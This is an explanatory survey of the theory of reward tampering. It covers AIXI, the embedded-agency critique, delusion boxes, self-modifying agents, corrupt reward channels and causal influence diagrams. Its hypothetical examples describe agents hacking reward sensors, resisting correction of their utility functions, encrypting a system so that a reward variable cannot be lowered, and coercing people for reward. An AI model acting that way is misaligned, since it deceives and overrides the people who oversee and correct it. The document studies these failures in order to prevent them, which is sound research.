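# Reward tampering, causal influence diagrams and the embedded-agency critique of AIXI

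## AIXI's boundary between agent and world, and the embedded-agency objection

In reward tampering, a learning agent raises its reward by interfering with the process that produces it, instead of doing the task its designer wanted. For example, a robot that earns points for a clean room could rewire the points counter instead of sweeping the floor. One line of theory on this problem grew out of universal AI, the study of ideal agents that learn in any computable environment. Its central model is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

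AIXI acts on its world from outside. Researchers who study embedded agency, in which an agent is part of the world it reasons about, object that no real machine is outside its world. From 2016 Tom Everitt, Hutter and colleagues built models in which an agent's actions can change its reward process and parts of the agent itself. From 2019 they drew these models as causal influence diagrams, graphs that show what an agent can affect, know and gain from. It is debatable whether this work addresses the embedded-agency objection or only repairs AIXI's reward channel, and the answer depends on where the boundary between agent and world lies in AIXI.

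### The interaction loop

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), the agent and environment take turns. In cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. Each action and each percept may depend on all the actions and percepts before it. Nonzero rewards can be rare. A chess player, for example, might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 in every other cycle.

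Hutter models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. One machine, $p$, is the agent's policy, the rule that turns a history into the next action. The other, $q$, is the environment. Only two tapes connect the machines, one on which $p$ writes actions for $q$ to read and one on which $q$ writes percepts for $p$ to read. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, and Hutter stipulates that these are "mutually inaccessible". Because this split resembles Descartes' separation of mind from body, writers on AIXI call the agent a Cartesian dualist.

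The reward comes from the environment $q$, which includes whatever computes it, and reaches the agent on the same tape as the camera image. Hutter singles out one part of the percept as reward because people will eventually be on the environment's side of the exchange, and they want to tell the agent what is good and bad rather than have the agent tell them.

### The formula

If the agent knew $q$, finding the best policy would be a matter of searching through its possible behaviours. AIXI does not know $q$. In the one-line version that Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives, it chooses its action in cycle $k$ by

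$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $q$ ranges over all programs that could be the environment, and $U$ is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any of them. $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ is the series of percepts that $q$ outputs when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ as input. The last sum runs over every program whose output matches a given series of percepts, and gives each the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. A program of 10 bits therefore counts eight times as much as one of 13 bits, so simple worlds start out more probable than complicated ones. Programs that contradict what the agent has already perceived drop out of the sum, which is how AIXI does all its learning. *Open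 Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) points out that the sum generalises Ray Solomonoff's prior for predicting sequences by adding actions. The actions have no weights of their own. They are inputs to the program, and no program has to model how the actions are produced.

The square bracket contains the total reward from the present cycle to the last cycle, $m$, when the agent's life ends. Maxima and sums alternate to its left. For each available action, AIXI averages over the percepts that might follow, assumes it will take the best action after each of them, averages again, and so on until cycle $m$. A chess program looks ahead in a similar way, but it considers an opponent's replies instead of averaging over percepts.

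According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), this is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, though another agent may collect more reward in a particular environment. This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the prior depends on the choice of $U$. In 2012 Hutter also wrote that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, and described choices of $U$ that make AIXI misbehave drastically.

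No computer can run AIXI exactly. Its actions are only limit-computable, meaning a program can approach them through successive guesses, but there is no general way to confirm that the latest guess is final. Hutter's bounded version, AIXI*tl*, competes with all agents up to a given program length $l$ and time per cycle $t$, and takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ computation time. Much rougher approximations have learned to play Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

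### Tampering with the reward and tampering with the agent

Critics object that AIXI would seize control of its reward and that it cannot understand that it is part of the world. These objections concern different parts of AIXI's formula, though they are easily confused.

A program $q$ can simulate anything computable, including the room, the robot's arm and the circuit that calculates the reward and sends it down the wire. Suppose the most probable program describes a world in which cleaning earns 0.6 per cycle, while ten cycles of soldering, which earn nothing, fix the counter at 1 permanently. Over $m$ cycles, cleaning earns $0.6m$ and soldering earns $m - 10$, so the agent solders if it has more than 25 cycles left. AIXI doesn't need a concept of tampering to find this plan, because $r_k$ is whatever number appears on the tape, and the bracket adds up those numbers regardless of how they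 got there.

In 2003 Hutter warned that an intelligent agent whose reward comes from people may manipulate or threaten them, and that where there are no people to manipulate, "AIXI may directly hack into its reward feedback". He expected AIXI to resist because such hacking is unlikely to help it survive in the long run, and he compared it to people who stay away from hard drugs. In his 2012 survey, he asked whether a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain would hack its reward, and gave the same answer, "likely no". His prediction depends on the consequences of hacking in a world like ours, and it fails wherever the hack is safe, as in the soldering example, where the robot loses nothing by it.

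Hutter was less hopeful in later work. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) refers to AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" and cites Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who in 2011 studied agents that had a "delusion box", a device for rewriting their own percepts.

Now suppose that the same arm can drop an anvil on the computer that runs the agent. A program in the mixture can describe the falling anvil, the crushed casing and a reward of zero in every cycle afterwards. It cannot describe a change in how the agent chooses, because every $q$ takes the full series of actions as its input, and the formula fills in the later actions by maximising, whatever has happened in the simulated room. A program may ignore those actions or garble their effect on the arm, but it cannot alter the rule that selects them. Wyeth and Hutter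 (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI's policy as "fixed and not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment".

Critics call this worry the anvil problem. As Wyeth summarises it in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, AIXI gives zero probability to being embedded in its environment, so a direct approximation of it would readily smash its own hardware. However, the mixture does include the program with the zero rewards, and AIXI could come to believe it if its percepts supported it, for instance if lesser damage to the casing had already reduced its reward. Wyeth suggests that pain evolved to fill a similar gap in humans. But AIXI cannot come to believe the zero-reward program in the obvious way, by reasoning that the computer does its thinking and would stop if broken.

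The reward circuit lies on the world's side of the boundary, while the policy lies on the agent's side. A designer could therefore remove AIXI's incentive to tamper with the circuit without fixing its inability to represent the possibility that a falling anvil could destroy it.

### Demski and Garrabrant's objection

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant develop the general objection, of which the anvil problem is one case, in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They introduce it with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he interacts with only through a screen and a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain, because the game cannot affect it. Emmy is playing real life. The environment she wants to improve contains her, and her brain is made of the same material as everything else in it.

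"Embedded Agency" uses AIXI as its formal model of Alexei and calls both "dualistic". Dualistic agents exist outside their environment and meet it only through set interactions. They have to be larger than the environment, and they tend not to reason about themselves because they are made of different stuff from the things they reason about. In AIXI's case the difference is mathematical, since the environments in its mixture are computable and AIXI is not, so none of the worlds it considers contains AIXI. Emmy, the embedded agent, is much smaller than her world and cannot store even one exact hypothesis about it. She therefore cannot begin the usual Bayesian procedure, which starts from a list of possible worlds and eliminates the refuted ones.

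It is also unclear what it means for Emmy to choose. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and pick the best input, but Emmy cannot do the same because her decision is itself a fact about her environment. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent may take either a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and wants as much money as possible. If the agent knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the \$5, taking the \$10 has probability zero, and computing the expected gain conditional on taking it requires dividing by zero.

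An agent that acts on logical proofs can fare worse. It may prove the statement "if I take the \$10, I get \$0" and therefore take the \$5. Taking the \$5 makes the statement true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first half is true. Demski and Garrabrant use Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, to show that one simple agent of this type will always find this proof and take the \$5 if it has enough time to search.

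AIXI would take the \$10. Its actions are free inputs to every program it considers, so it can determine what each program would return for either bill without first predicting which one it will take. The boundary that critics want to remove also makes AIXI's choices well defined, which is a large part of why removing it is hard.

Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into four problem areas, which they regard as entangled aspects of a single problem:

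- Decision theory: how to choose when the choice is itself a fact about the environment, which may also contain copies of the agent.
- Embedded world-models: how to form good beliefs about a world that is too big for the agent to model exactly.
- Robust delegation: how an agent can create a more intelligent successor, or become one, without its goals getting lost on the way.
- Subsystem alignment: how to keep the parts of an agent from working against the whole or against each other.

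Reward tampering is closest to robust delegation, whose open problems include learning the goals of a less intelligent principal and getting a system to accept corrections to itself.

Wyeth, who defends AIXI, grants that it is a Cartesian dualist and that this is not a realistic model of a machine built in our universe, but disputes how much this matters. Wyeth argues that people got by as dualists for thousands of years, that no major approach to machine learning deals with embeddedness either, and that some small modification of AIXI will probably be enough. The point about machine learning extends the objection to other approaches but does not answer it. Wyeth's complaint about rigour is stronger. In the LessWrong post that accompanied the 2025 paper, Wyeth reports looking for a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent and finding none, and *Embedded Agency* describes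 itself as an informal survey.

Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as "a bit of a foil". They want to understand Emmy as clearly as AIXI lets them understand Alexei. Hutter has since worked on embedded variants of AIXI, including the agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which predict their own actions as well as their percepts.

### Four questions for a model of reward tampering

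*Embedded Agency* lists four properties of an embedded agent: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and its parts resemble the rest of the world. Each property suggests a question to ask about any model meant to move beyond AIXI.

1. Which parts of the agent are variables in the world? For AIXI, the sensors and the reward circuit can be. The policy, the prior and the planning procedure cannot.
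2. Does the designer still fix the action and observation channels in advance? In AIXI the two tapes are there before the first cycle, and nothing that happens later adds a third.
3. Can the agent fit inside its own world model? AIXI cannot, since it is harder to compute than any program in its mixture.
4. Can the agent represent itself? A rough self-model would do here, even for an agent too large for an exact one. In 2012 Hutter raised the question of whether AIXI has and uses a model of itself, including aspects of its own algorithm, and left it open. A program in the mixture could contain a crude imitation of AIXI as one more object in the room, but the formula would still treat the agent's own actions as inputs from outside, with no link to the imitation.

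## What universal-AI researchers placed inside the modelled world, 2011 to 2018

AIXI's environment programs can contain the circuit that calculates its reward, but not the rule by which it chooses its actions. Between 2011 and 2018, researchers in universal AI built models that placed more of the agent inside the modelled world. In some of these models the agent's code or policy can change, while in others only its observations or rewards can, and the agent remains as separate from its world as AIXI is.

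### The delusion box

The usual models put the agent "outside" its environment, which Ring and Orseau call a strong and unrealistic assumption in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave an agent patterned on AIXI control over its own inputs through a "delusion box" that stands between its sensors and an inner environment. Each of the agent's actions consists of an ordinary action and a program $d_t$. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action with an observation $o^e_t$, the box runs $d_t$ on that observation, and the agent receives only the result, $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged.

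A reinforcement-learning agent, whose reward is part of its observation, can program the box to output the maximum reward of 1 forever. It has to learn that the box exists, however. Let $P$ be the probability that it gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Per step, using the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent assumes perfect rewards in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

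$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the threshold is two thirds.

Ring and Orseau also considered agents without a reward signal. An agent whose goal is a certain series of observations will feed itself those observations if that is quicker than bringing them about in the inner environment. An agent that wants to predict its inputs will replace them with something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to leave the box alone, because it learns nothing about the inner environment from a sequence it programmed itself. Replacing the reward with another goal is therefore not enough to prevent self-deception if the agent judges its success by observations it can forge. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", and prove them only in part.

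They then placed the agent's code in the inner environment, so that the environment could read and overwrite it. In a simplified case, the code can only be replaced by a "simpleton" program that always receives zero reward. An optimal reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box then gets a reward of 1 for each step its code survives and 0 otherwise, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code.

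This model moved far from AIXI by placing the agent's code in the world, but an "external, infinitely fast" device still executes that code. A falling anvil could corrupt the program but could not break the machine that runs it. A year later, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) also made the agent's memory part of the environment, which can then alter it. In some such environments, only an agent that acts partly at random can be optimal.

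### Rewriting the policy and the utility function

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system, even one able to modify itself, will protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three ways an agent might calculate value.

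In their model, an action is a pair, $a_t = (\check a_t, \pi_{t+1})$. The world action $\check a_t$ might be a chess move, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy that will choose the next action. In a second version, the agent instead picks its next utility function $u_{t+1}$, which gives each history a score between 0 and 1. An agent that wants to stay as it is picks its present policy or utility function again. The action contains a name for the policy, such as a program text, rather than the policy itself. Some policies have no name, because if every policy could appear in an action, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself.

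The model's assumption that agents can make any modification at any time is a deliberate exaggeration. A proof that such an agent will not modify itself also applies to agents with fewer opportunities to do so.

The three value functions differ in which utility function scores the future and which policy the agent expects to be in charge of it. Leaving out the histories on which each term depends, they are

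$$Q^{\text{he}} = \mathbb{E}[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}],\qquad Q^{\text{ig}} = \mathbb{E}[u_t + \gamma V^{\text{ig},\pi}],\qquad Q^{\text{re}} = \mathbb{E}[u_t + \gamma V^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later utility. Everitt and colleagues call the corresponding agents hedonistic, ignorant and realistic.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy expected to act later | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
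|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Current or future, with the same result | Seeks it | Cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Current | Future | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

Suppose a chess agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent will exploit the bug. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the change has a value of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, the highest any policy can have, and the agent no longer needs to win at chess. A realistic agent will not exploit the bug, because it evaluates the future with its current utility function and predicts that its altered self would play badly.

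An ignorant agent gives the same value to two plans that differ only in what they do to the agent itself, because it assumes that its present policy will choose every later action. Everitt and colleagues count it as self-modification when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer. They also note that agents built on a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant in this sense, as AIXI is.

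The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to will also choose optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function. A policy that acts worse than the original after some possible percept has a lower expected value, because every percept has a positive probability, so an optimal agent won't pick it. Bill Hibbard had proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. The new theorem covers all optimal policies, but only for histories that the agent actually brings about.

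The paper calls it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent performs well, because the agent's value function is defined by the standard that measures its performance. The proof also relies on strong assumptions: the agent knows how each action will change it, nobody else can change it, and modifications affect its percepts only through the actions that follow. Even where the theorem holds, its result may be unwelcome, because a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a badly chosen utility function. It will also want to stop learning if learning would change its utility function.

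The theorem also does not protect against reward tampering. The chess agent will not rewrite its utility function, but it may still rewrite the chessboard program to report a win.

### Reward as evidence about a utility function

A companion paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), defines wireheading as subverting the evidence or reward that comes from the environment. In its model, a principal, such as a chess judge, looks at the state of the world $s$ and issues an inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$, where $u^*$ is the true utility function. The agent sees only $r = d_s(\check r)$, where $d_s$ describes how the state of its sensors affects the signal. If the agent has fixed its sensor at 1, $d_s$ maps every inner reward to 1.

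An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent maximises $r$, whereas a value reinforcement learner uses $r$ as evidence about $u^*$ and tries to maximise $u^*$. This alone does not prevent sensor tampering, because the agent can choose its evidence. Suppose it can either keep a game in a neutral position or lose, and it considers two utility functions that both give the neutral position 0. Under $u_1$, which has probability 2/3 and is correct, losing is worth −1. Under $u_2$, which has probability 1/3, losing is worth +1. If the agent loses and fixes its sensor at 1, the reward it sees will be compatible only with $u_2$, and it will become certain that losing was good. It therefore values this plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0, so it loses on purpose.

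Everitt and Hutter prevent this by constraining the agent's actions. The agent's belief $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability of seeing reward $r$ in state $s$, including the effects of any tampering. Its belief $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the true utility of $s$ is $r$, given its prior over utility functions. The agent may take an action only if $B(r\mid s) = C(r\mid s)$ for every reward and every state that might result. Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails this test, because $B$ assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while $C$ assigns it only $\tfrac13$. The agent can still lose without tampering, but the expected utility is $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1) = -\tfrac13$, so it prefers the neutral position.

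Under the constraint the agent cannot expect its own choice to shift its beliefs about $u^*$ in any particular direction. Deciding to look in the fridge should not make anyone more confident that there is milk in it, though seeing milk should. The agent's value function then reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

which does not contain the reward it sees. The designer never has to list which actions count as wireheading.

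Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four sensor conditions: honest, inverted, fixed at −3 or fixed at +3. The agent could choose its state directly. A reinforcement-learning agent always chose one with the sensor fixed at +3. Under most parameter settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with an honest sensor. This confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about agents that have to learn how their actions affect their sensors.

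The theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it leaves open how to construct two sets of beliefs that agree wherever the sensor is accurate. The test also misses some tampering. Both utility functions predict a reward of 0 in the neutral position, so a sensor stuck at 0 goes unnoticed. Everitt and Hutter assume that such tampering is rare unless the agent has a reason to cause it. In their model, the agent can tamper only with the reward signal, and nothing that happens in the world can corrupt its beliefs or the constraint on its actions.

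### Corrupt reward channels

Rewards can be wrong without anyone intending it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor in the shower and from then on receives the maximum reward there. They model such cases as a corrupt-reward Markov decision process, which extends the standard model of a world that moves from state to state in response to an agent's actions. Each state has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ and a corruption function $C_s$, and the agent sees $\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$. They measure an agent's failure by its regret, which is how much less true reward it receives than an agent that knows the environment.

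Without assumptions about the corruption, no agent can do well. Every true reward function has a mirror image, in which a state worth 0.9 is worth 0.1 and a different corruption produces the same observations. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and over $t$ steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. The robot may suspect the reward it gets in the shower, but the reward for baking cakes could equally be the corrupt one.

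Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough either. Everitt and colleagues examined easy worlds, in which the agent can never get stuck, can stay in any state and has many good states to choose from. Even there, an agent that used the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward did as badly in the worst case as one that simply maximised the observed reward. With 100 states at risk of corruption, both could have an average regret of 0.99 per step, where 1 is the maximum. Each agent settles on the state that looks best, which in some possible worlds is corrupt and almost worthless. This counts against relying on value reinforcement learning alone, because a faulty sensor can corrupt the reward without any deliberate act that a constraint could forbid.

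An ordinary reinforcement learner can check a state's reward only from within that state, so the robot never gets evidence that the reward it observes in the shower is wrong. Richer data can solve this. Suppose at most $q$ states are corrupt. If the agent can learn the value of every state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states, it can work out the true reward function in finite time, because a majority of the reports must be right. With one corrupt state, reports from three different states are enough. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen about the shower, a supervisor could evaluate situations for it in the laboratory, or it could learn from stories, which describe many situations and are available in many places.

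Randomisation helps where such data are missing. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest. In the easy worlds, with the best choice of threshold, its average regret is at most $1-(1-\sqrt{q/|S|})^2$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the bound is about 0.06. The method works because a random choice among many good states will probably miss the ones with inflated rewards, which a maximiser seeks out. Everitt and colleagues also define a version for less convenient worlds, but it has to evaluate every stationary policy and is impractical.

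This model covers more of what can go wrong between the true reward and the agent than its predecessors did, but it adds nothing else to the modelled world, so the shower can corrupt the robot's reward but not its policy.

### The policy as a node in the causal graph

Everitt and Hutter (2018) again placed the policy inside the modelled world in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a technical report dated 22 June 2018. Its section "Modeling Embedded Agents" begins with the objection that both universal AI and the standard models of reinforcement learning treat the agent as separate from its environment. Everitt and Hutter point out that in the real world, the environment may influence an agent by means other than its observations, for instance by damaging its internals.

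They draw the interaction as a causal graph, with nodes for states, actions and percepts and arrows from causes to effects. In the version without embedding, a single policy $\pi$ points to every action and nothing points to $\pi$. In the embedded version there is a policy node for each time step, and an additional equation connects them:

$$\pi_{t+1} = f_\pi(\pi_t, s_t, a_t).$$

The node $\pi_t$ describes how the agent at time $t$ would respond to every possible series of future observations. This includes ordinary learning, so a robot that learns where the stairs are does not change its policy in this sense. The function $f_\pi$ covers only influences that bypass the senses, such as a crushed circuit or a change to the source code. Because the state $s_t$ is one of its inputs, the world can influence changes to the policy, whereas in the 2016 model only the agent's own choice could change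 it.

With the extra equation, the environment model also predicts the agent's actions, which AIXI's programs only receive as input. The environment $\mu$ assigns probabilities to complete histories of states, policies, actions and percepts, so a falling anvil can change how the agent chooses.

However, once the agent's choices are events in the world, it is less clear how to evaluate a policy. Everitt and Hutter use the do-operator from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, which sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the consequences follow. They apply it in two ways:

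- $\mu(\cdot\mid do(\pi_t=\pi))$ installs the policy $\pi$ at time $t$ and allows later events to change it.
- $\mu(\cdot\mid do(\pi_{t:\infty}=\pi))$ holds $\pi$ in place at time $t$ and at every later step, whatever happens to the agent.

To see the difference, suppose an agent acts for three steps. A safe policy earns a reward of 1 in each step. A risky policy earns 2 in the first step and would earn 1 in each later step if it stayed in place, but its first action causes it to be replaced by a policy that earns 0.

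| Policy | Value if the agent ignores replacement | Value if the agent foresees replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Risky | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 |

An agent that uses $do(\pi_{t:\infty}=\pi)$ expects 4 from the risky policy, so it takes the risk and ends up with 2, while an agent that uses $do(\pi_t=\pi)$ expects 2 and declines. If replacement happened only with probability $p$, the risky policy would be worth $4-2p$, and the second agent would decline it only if $p$ were above one half. The policy node lets the agent represent the danger, but whether the agent avoids it depends on its beliefs about its world.

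The report calls the two agents "self-corruption unaware" and "self-corruption aware". They correspond to the ignorant and realistic agents of 2016, and awareness again has a drawback. An aware agent defends itself against hackers and takes care when it improves its own code, but it also has a reason to resist its designers. It will resist being made unaware, for example. An unaware agent will let its designers make it aware or correct its reward function, though the correction may not reach any helper agents it has built.

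Everitt and Hutter regard a loss of goals as worse than most other accidents. An agent with a broken arm usually leaves the world about as valuable, judged by its original utility function, as if the agent had never existed. If that utility function is corrupted, the agent is likely to make the world considerably worse by the same measure, because it is still capable and now pursues something else.

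Awareness does not prevent reward tampering either. An aware agent that maximises its reward signal will protect its disposition to do so, but will still corrupt the reward function that produces the signal. To remove this incentive, the report has the agent score simulated futures with its present reward function, a method called "simulation optimization" in the report and current-RF optimization in later work. The policy node and this method therefore solve separate problems, and an agent could have one without the other.

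The report uses the graph in a procedure for finding faults. The designer draws a node for everything the agent might influence, including parts of the agent, and then checks whether each node could be wrong or misleading from the start and whether the agent or something else could modify it. In one imagined case, an automated system administrator discovers a variable in memory that matches its reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range and begins to encrypt the system so that nobody can lower it again.

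Even when a person controls the reward, an agent can corrupt it by coercing that person or faking the feedback. In one scenario, a household robot takes its owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever it receives less than full reward. In another, an AI that runs a city government learns from feedback on a website and finds that it can submit the feedback itself. The procedure assumes that the action and observation channels are objective and known in advance.

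### Learning what produces the reward

In most of these models, the designer had already specified how the agent could tamper. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), asked whether an agent would find a way to tamper on its own. They imagine a magic box whose screen accurately shows how good the state of the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

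Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far: its reward may equal the number on the box or the number in front of the camera. They predict different rewards only if something comes between the screen and the lens, so a curious agent has a reason to hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward rises, the agent has learned that the reward depends on what the camera sees. Its best plan is then to keep the paper in place and stop anyone from taking it away.

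Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably intervene in this way, with catastrophic results. Their argument depends on several assumptions, and it no longer applies if a designer can make any one of them false. The agent must be at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses, it must plan rationally under uncertainty, and it must lose little by running the test. It must not start out with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers had in mind. It also needs enough options to gain control of its reward and enough skill to overcome people who try to stop it.

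The agent in this argument does not need a policy node. It can work out how to seize its reward once it learns which physical object determines that reward, even if it treats itself as entirely separate from the world.

### What prompted each step

The worry about AIXI's reward is older than any of these models. Hutter himself gave a warning in 2003, and Dixon-Luinenburg (2020) records on LessWrong that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had argued before 2011 that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau added the more general objection that agents do not exist outside their worlds. Their 2012 paper, "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence", used the word "embedded" years before Demski and Garrabrant made it the name of a field.

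Everitt's models build on this work. The self-modification paper describes its policy model as similar to those of Orseau and Ring, and Orseau commented on a draft. Value reinforcement learning uses the delusion function from the 2011 paper, and the idea behind its constraint comes from Stuart Armstrong's principle that an agent should not expect its own actions to shift its ethics. Orseau co-wrote the 2017 paper, which also drew on recent failures of real systems, including a boat-racing program that collected points by going round in circles. In the 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter credit Toby Ord with the initial idea of structuring the different types of wireheading, and Pedro Ortega with helping on the causal graphs and suggesting that they develop an abstract method.

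Demski and Garrabrant first published *Embedded Agency* as a series of posts in the autumn of 2018, some months after the report with the policy node, so it cannot have prompted these models. But Everitt and Hutter had met the concerns behind the embedded-agency critique at least two years before it appeared under that name. The 2016 self-modification paper "grew out of a MIRIx workshop", part of a programme through which MIRI, where Demski and Garrabrant worked, supported local research groups. The paper also cites MIRI's work on value learning and on corrigibility, the willingness of an agent to accept correction.

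## Causal influence diagrams with a reward function the agent can change

In Everitt and Hutter's 2018 causal graph, the agent's policy is one node among many. The graph does not distinguish the agent's choices from other events or show its objective, so a designer cannot tell from the graph alone whether the agent would gain anything by changing a particular node. From 2019, Everitt and several colleagues used causal influence diagrams, which mark both the agent's choices and its objective. These diagrams combine Pearl's causal graphs with influence diagrams, which analysts had traditionally drawn to help people make better decisions. Everitt and his colleagues used them to predict how a machine trained to pursue an objective would behave.

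### Nodes, arrows and policies

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define a causal influence diagram as a directed acyclic graph, which means that its arrows never lead back to where they started. It has three types of node:

- A decision node, drawn as a square, is a choice that the agent makes.
- A utility node, drawn as a diamond, is a number that the agent wants to be high. If there are several, the agent maximises their expected sum.
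- A chance node, drawn as a circle, is anything else that matters, such as the position of a rock or the opinions of a user.

An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one variable can causally affect another. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link and usually dotted, means that the agent knows the variable's value when it makes the decision. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action based only on this information. For example, if no information link runs from the reward function to a decision, the agent must decide without knowing the reward function, though it may be able to infer something about it from past rewards.

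The diagram describes only the structure of a problem. The designer must also specify how likely each value of a chance or utility node is, given the values of the nodes with arrows into it. The agent chooses a policy for the decision nodes.

In one example from *Agent Incentives*, an algorithm recommends posts to a user. The choice of posts is the decision node and the number of clicks is the utility node. The posts affect the clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The algorithm has a model of the user's original opinions, so an information link runs from that model to the choice of posts.

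### What a missing path rules out

An event is an instrumental goal for an agent if the agent can bring it about and would get more reward as a result. In a diagram, effects travel only along the arrows, so influencing a variable $X$ can be an instrumental goal only if $X$ lies on a directed path from a decision node to a utility node (a path that follows the arrows).

The path has to reach $X$ and continue beyond it. The recommender would benefit from controlling the user's original opinions, since they affect clicks, but no path leads from the choice of posts to those opinions. If the posts also kept the user awake, and tiredness had no effect on clicks, the algorithm might well reduce the user's sleep, but only as a side effect. The user's influenced opinions meet both conditions because they lie on the path from posts to clicks.

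*Agent Incentives* gives a formal version of this idea, the instrumental control incentive. Let $U$ be the agent's utility, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility it would get if $X$ took the value it has under decision $d$ while everything else stayed as it is under the agent's policy. There is an incentive to control $X$ if, in some situation that the agent may face and for some $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \text{pa}_D]\neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid \text{pa}_D]$$

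for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, where $\text{pa}_D$ is what the agent knows when it decides.

Suppose a user clicks three times on an angry post and twice on a calm one. Angry posts also harden the user's opinions, which adds a fourth click. The best policy is to show the angry post. If the algorithm showed it but the user's opinions stayed as a calm post would have left them, the user would click three times instead of four. One click therefore depends on the change in opinions, so the algorithm has an incentive to control them. If hardened opinions added no clicks, the user would click three times either way, and the algorithm would have no such incentive. The diagram would have the same arrows whether or not hardened opinions added clicks.

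A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow from one variable to another means only that the second may depend on the first. The probabilities that complete the diagram may make that dependence zero. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a diagram with one decision, some choice of probabilities creates an incentive to control $X$ if and only if there is a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. No other test that uses only the graph could therefore rule out more.

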